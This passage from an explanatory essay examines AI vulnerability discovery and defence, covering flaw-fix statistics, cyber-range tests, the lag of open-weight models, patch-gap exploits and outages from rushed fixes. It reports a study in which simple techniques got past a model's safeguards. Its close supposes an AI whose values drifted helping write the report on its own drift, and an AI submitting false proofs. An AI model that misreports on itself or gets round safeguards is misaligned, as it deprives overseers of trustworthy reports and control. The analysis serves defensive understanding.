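| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The reported flaws include 3,225 that went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be mistakes. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked, but they started with those that seemed most serious, so the other 31,590 may contain a higher share of false alarms.

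Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write fixes and were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports. By contrast, companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, even with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. This suggests that the shortage is mainly of people with the time and authority to change the code, rather than of AI that can work out the changes. Paying maintainers could relieve that shortage fairly quickly.

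The security writer Bruce Schneier distrusts these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, followed Anthropic's public ledger for five months and reported many discrepancies, though it considers AI extremely useful for finding flaws.

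Withholding details of an unfixed flaw is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders relying on a company that sells the model. Mozilla's result is stronger evidence for the defence, because the fixes are in a browser that anyone can inspect. Anthropic's low count of fixes is more believable than a high one, since it makes the programme look worse. The count may be slightly too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

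### Whether software can run out of flaws

Mozilla argues that defenders can now win outright. Attackers used to have the advantage because a skilled person could spend months finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. If AI can cheaply find every flaw such a person could, defenders can find them first. Mozilla has seen no type of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and the model has found none that the best human researchers could not have found. Engineers built Firefox in separate parts so that people could reason about it, and Mozilla believes that "the defects are finite" and that it will soon be possible to find them all.

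A finite number can still be very large, and developers keep adding to it. Suppose they add *b* new flaws a year and find and fix a fraction *r* of those already there. The number of flaws settles at

$$N = \frac{b}{r}$$

If a program gains 100 new flaws a year and developers fix 10% of the existing ones each year, the total levels off at 1,000 flaws. If AI raises the share fixed to 50%, the total falls to 200. But if AI also lets developers write five times as much code, with as many mistakes per line as before, the total goes back up to 1,000.

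Mozilla itself raises this danger in a footnote. As AI writes more software, programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws could multiply at least as fast as the ability to find them. This is a measurable version of Petillo's disagreement about growth rates, since a company could count how many flaws its AI-written code adds each year and what share of them its reviewers remove.

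Removing flaws helps even if some remain, and the benefit is more than proportional when an attack needs two of them. Firefox runs each website inside a sealed compartment, so an attacker often has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with a flaw in the compartment. If there are 40 of the first kind and 25 of the second, there are 1,000 possible pairs. Cutting both kinds to a fifth, leaving 8 and 5, reduces that to 40 pairs. An attacker still needs only one working pair, but would have to search much harder to find it.

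Repairs can add new flaws. In November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. The company traced the failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing that summer.

### What proofs leave exposed

Developers have formally verified some small programs rather than only searching them for flaws. The best-known example is seL4, which controls which parts of a computer's memory other programs may use. It has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its developers spent roughly 20 person-years on the original proof and the tools for it. At that rate, verifying a 20-million-line program would take about 46,000 person-years.

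AI could greatly reduce the work needed to prove that software meets its specification. This is also an unusually safe job to give an AI, because a simple program checks each step of the proof, so a dishonest AI would gain nothing by submitting a false one. People would still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes the right behaviour.

A proof that software is correct holds only if its assumptions are true. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and the small part of the code written in a lower-level language all worked correctly. In 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that could let one program read another's secrets even when both were written correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, all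 outside the parts that the proofs covered. The bugs were in the specifications, the checking tools and the places where verified code met ordinary code.

A proof also doesn't stop someone from tricking an employee into handing over a password. Verified software closes off some routes of attack almost completely, so it is most valuable for small, critical parts such as the rules that kept the factory's reactor between 1 and 8 bar. Attackers would then concentrate on whatever had not been verified.

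### What the attack tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into without help. One range simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

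AISI has since built three new ranges with stronger security measures. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

The test conditions limit what the earlier result implies about attacks on real companies. On the 32-step range, the model starts with a foothold in the network. AISI also noted that its ranges at that time had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alarms.

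The missing defenders could matter a great deal. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and at each one there is a 5% chance that somebody notices and throws the intruder out. The attack succeeds only 19% of the time. At 10% per step, it succeeds about 3% of the time. But if each attempt cost $100 and failed attempts cost the attacker nothing else, one success would still cost only about $3,000 on average. Detection protects a company much better if the company also learns from each failed attack and closes the route the intruder used.

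Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on tests that use real software and hardware.

| Level of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did much better than Sol at three of the levels, but neither solved any of the elite challenges. The difficulty labels are a poor predictor of AI performance, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

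OpenAI rates a model as Critical, its highest level of danger, if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-secured real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that early evaluations were strong enough that it couldn't rule out this level. Being unable to rule it out seems a sensible standard for deciding on safeguards, because underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake, but it doesn't measure how often the model would beat a company that was actively defending itself.

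### About six months of warning

Defenders with early access to a model have an advantage only until attackers get a similar one. The most likely source is an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download and run, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared such models with the best closed ones for the research group Epoch AI. The leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

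In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It finds that the gap has roughly held since July. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched. Even if the gap stays the same, attackers' tools keep getting better, because open-weight models improve as closed ones do.

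Anthropic's early-access programme is a direct example. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived about five months after Anthropic announced it. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for a competitor of Zhipu AI, which developed GLM-5.3, but the US government's AI testing centre also published an assessment of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

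Five months was too short for the repairs, which are the slow part of the defence and had barely begun when the head start ended. Even in early November, some 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software had no known fix, though many were probably minor and an attacker with GLM-5.3 wouldn't find them all.

Organisations also take a long time to install existing fixes. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that they took about 55 days after a fix came out to repair half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. After a year, 8% were still open. In Anthropic's programme, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix. If that is added to the 55 days, half of the affected systems would be safe in about ten weeks, well within a six-month head start. But attackers can target the systems that are slowest to be fixed, which would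 still be vulnerable long after the head start ended.

Releasing a fix can also help attackers, because the change to the code can reveal where the flaw was. They can then exploit the flaw against each user who hasn't installed the update. Turning a fix into a working attack used to require scarce experts. Mythos Preview did it without help for 8 of the 18 recent Firefox security fixes that Anthropic gave it. It also did so for 8 of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

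Open models can also develop some cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for months to protect people who update late, but this protects them much less if an AI can work out the flaw from the fix. Defenders' head start on a flaw can therefore shrink from months to days once the fix is public, regardless of the gap between the best closed and open models.

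### The cost of hurrying

Installing fixes faster carries a risk, because an untested update can break the system it was meant to protect. Euronews' *PHP flaw* (2026) reported that websites across Europe went offline because of a flaw in PHP.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a much bigger cluster of failures in November. Besides Microsoft's outage, a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Apple's services and an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed on the same day.

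The evidence doesn't support blaming AI for all of these outages. The US government said it had no indication that they were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said its failure did not stem from AI. Only the NSA's outage has a stated connection to AI. The agency attributed it to routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that systems hadn't come back up properly after the repairs that followed the PHP alert. If Clayton is right, AI contributed by finding a flaw that people then hurried to fix.

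Faster attackers make people less safe even if defenders respond as well as possible. Suppose an update has a 5% chance of causing a serious outage if a company installs it untested, and each week of testing halves that chance. While it waits, the company has a 0.5% chance per week of an equally serious attack. Its best choice is to test for about three weeks, which leaves a total risk of about 2.1%. If AI raises the weekly chance of attack to 4%, the best choice is to install the update at once, with a 5% risk of an outage. The company's risk has more than doubled, and most of the harm will come from outages that look like the company's own mistakes.

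Better automated testing could reduce the 5%, and AI should be good at that. Companies can also gain time with measures that don't depend on any one fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at every login.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) discusses the rush of serious flaws announced in what people called "Black October". He notes that emergency responders are stretched, but thinks this "seems like the system working", as more people join the effort to repair the internet. He expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. His reading fits the evidence so far, since most of the surge has come from people reporting flaws in order to fix them. But a surge of successful attacks could come later, as open models improve.

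### How far the lesson carries

Software is unusually easy to repair. Engineers can try a fix on a copy, send it to every machine at almost no cost, and restore a backup if it goes wrong. Defence has still fallen behind the discovery of flaws, which is a reason to expect worse in fields where repair is slower. But software is also easier to attack, since attackers need no laboratory or raw materials and can try again within minutes, so defenders in other fields might do better than they have in computer security.

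A vaccine is the closest thing to a security fix for the human body, but it takes far longer to test and deliver, and doctors can't remove it from a patient who reacts badly. They also can't restore a sick person from a backup, as they could a computer. Stopping the first infections therefore matters more in biology than it does in computing.

Flaws in institutions can be harder to fix than mistakes in software such as PHP, because somebody may benefit from keeping them. For example, a gap in the rules on ordering synthetic DNA may save a company money, and closing it takes a law that the company can oppose. Legislators also can't test the law without applying it to real people, though they can sometimes try it in one region first.

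An AI's own values are a harder case because the AI is itself software. Its owners can copy it, test the copy and return to an earlier version, but they have no clear way to tell that something is wrong. A security firm can confirm a flaw by demonstrating a break-in that anyone else can repeat. Nobody has a similar way to show that the factory AI cares slightly less about patients than it did last year, and people don't agree on exactly how much it should care. Retraining the AI to correct one fault may also weaken something else. All ten of Anthropic's retrained models, for example, got worse at following instructions.

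The flaws in PHP also stayed in place until somebody found them. They didn't spread by making websites run better, and they couldn't mislead the people looking for them. By contrast, the factory AI's over-ordering program spread because it kept the machines running, and an AI whose values had drifted might help write the report on whether they had drifted.
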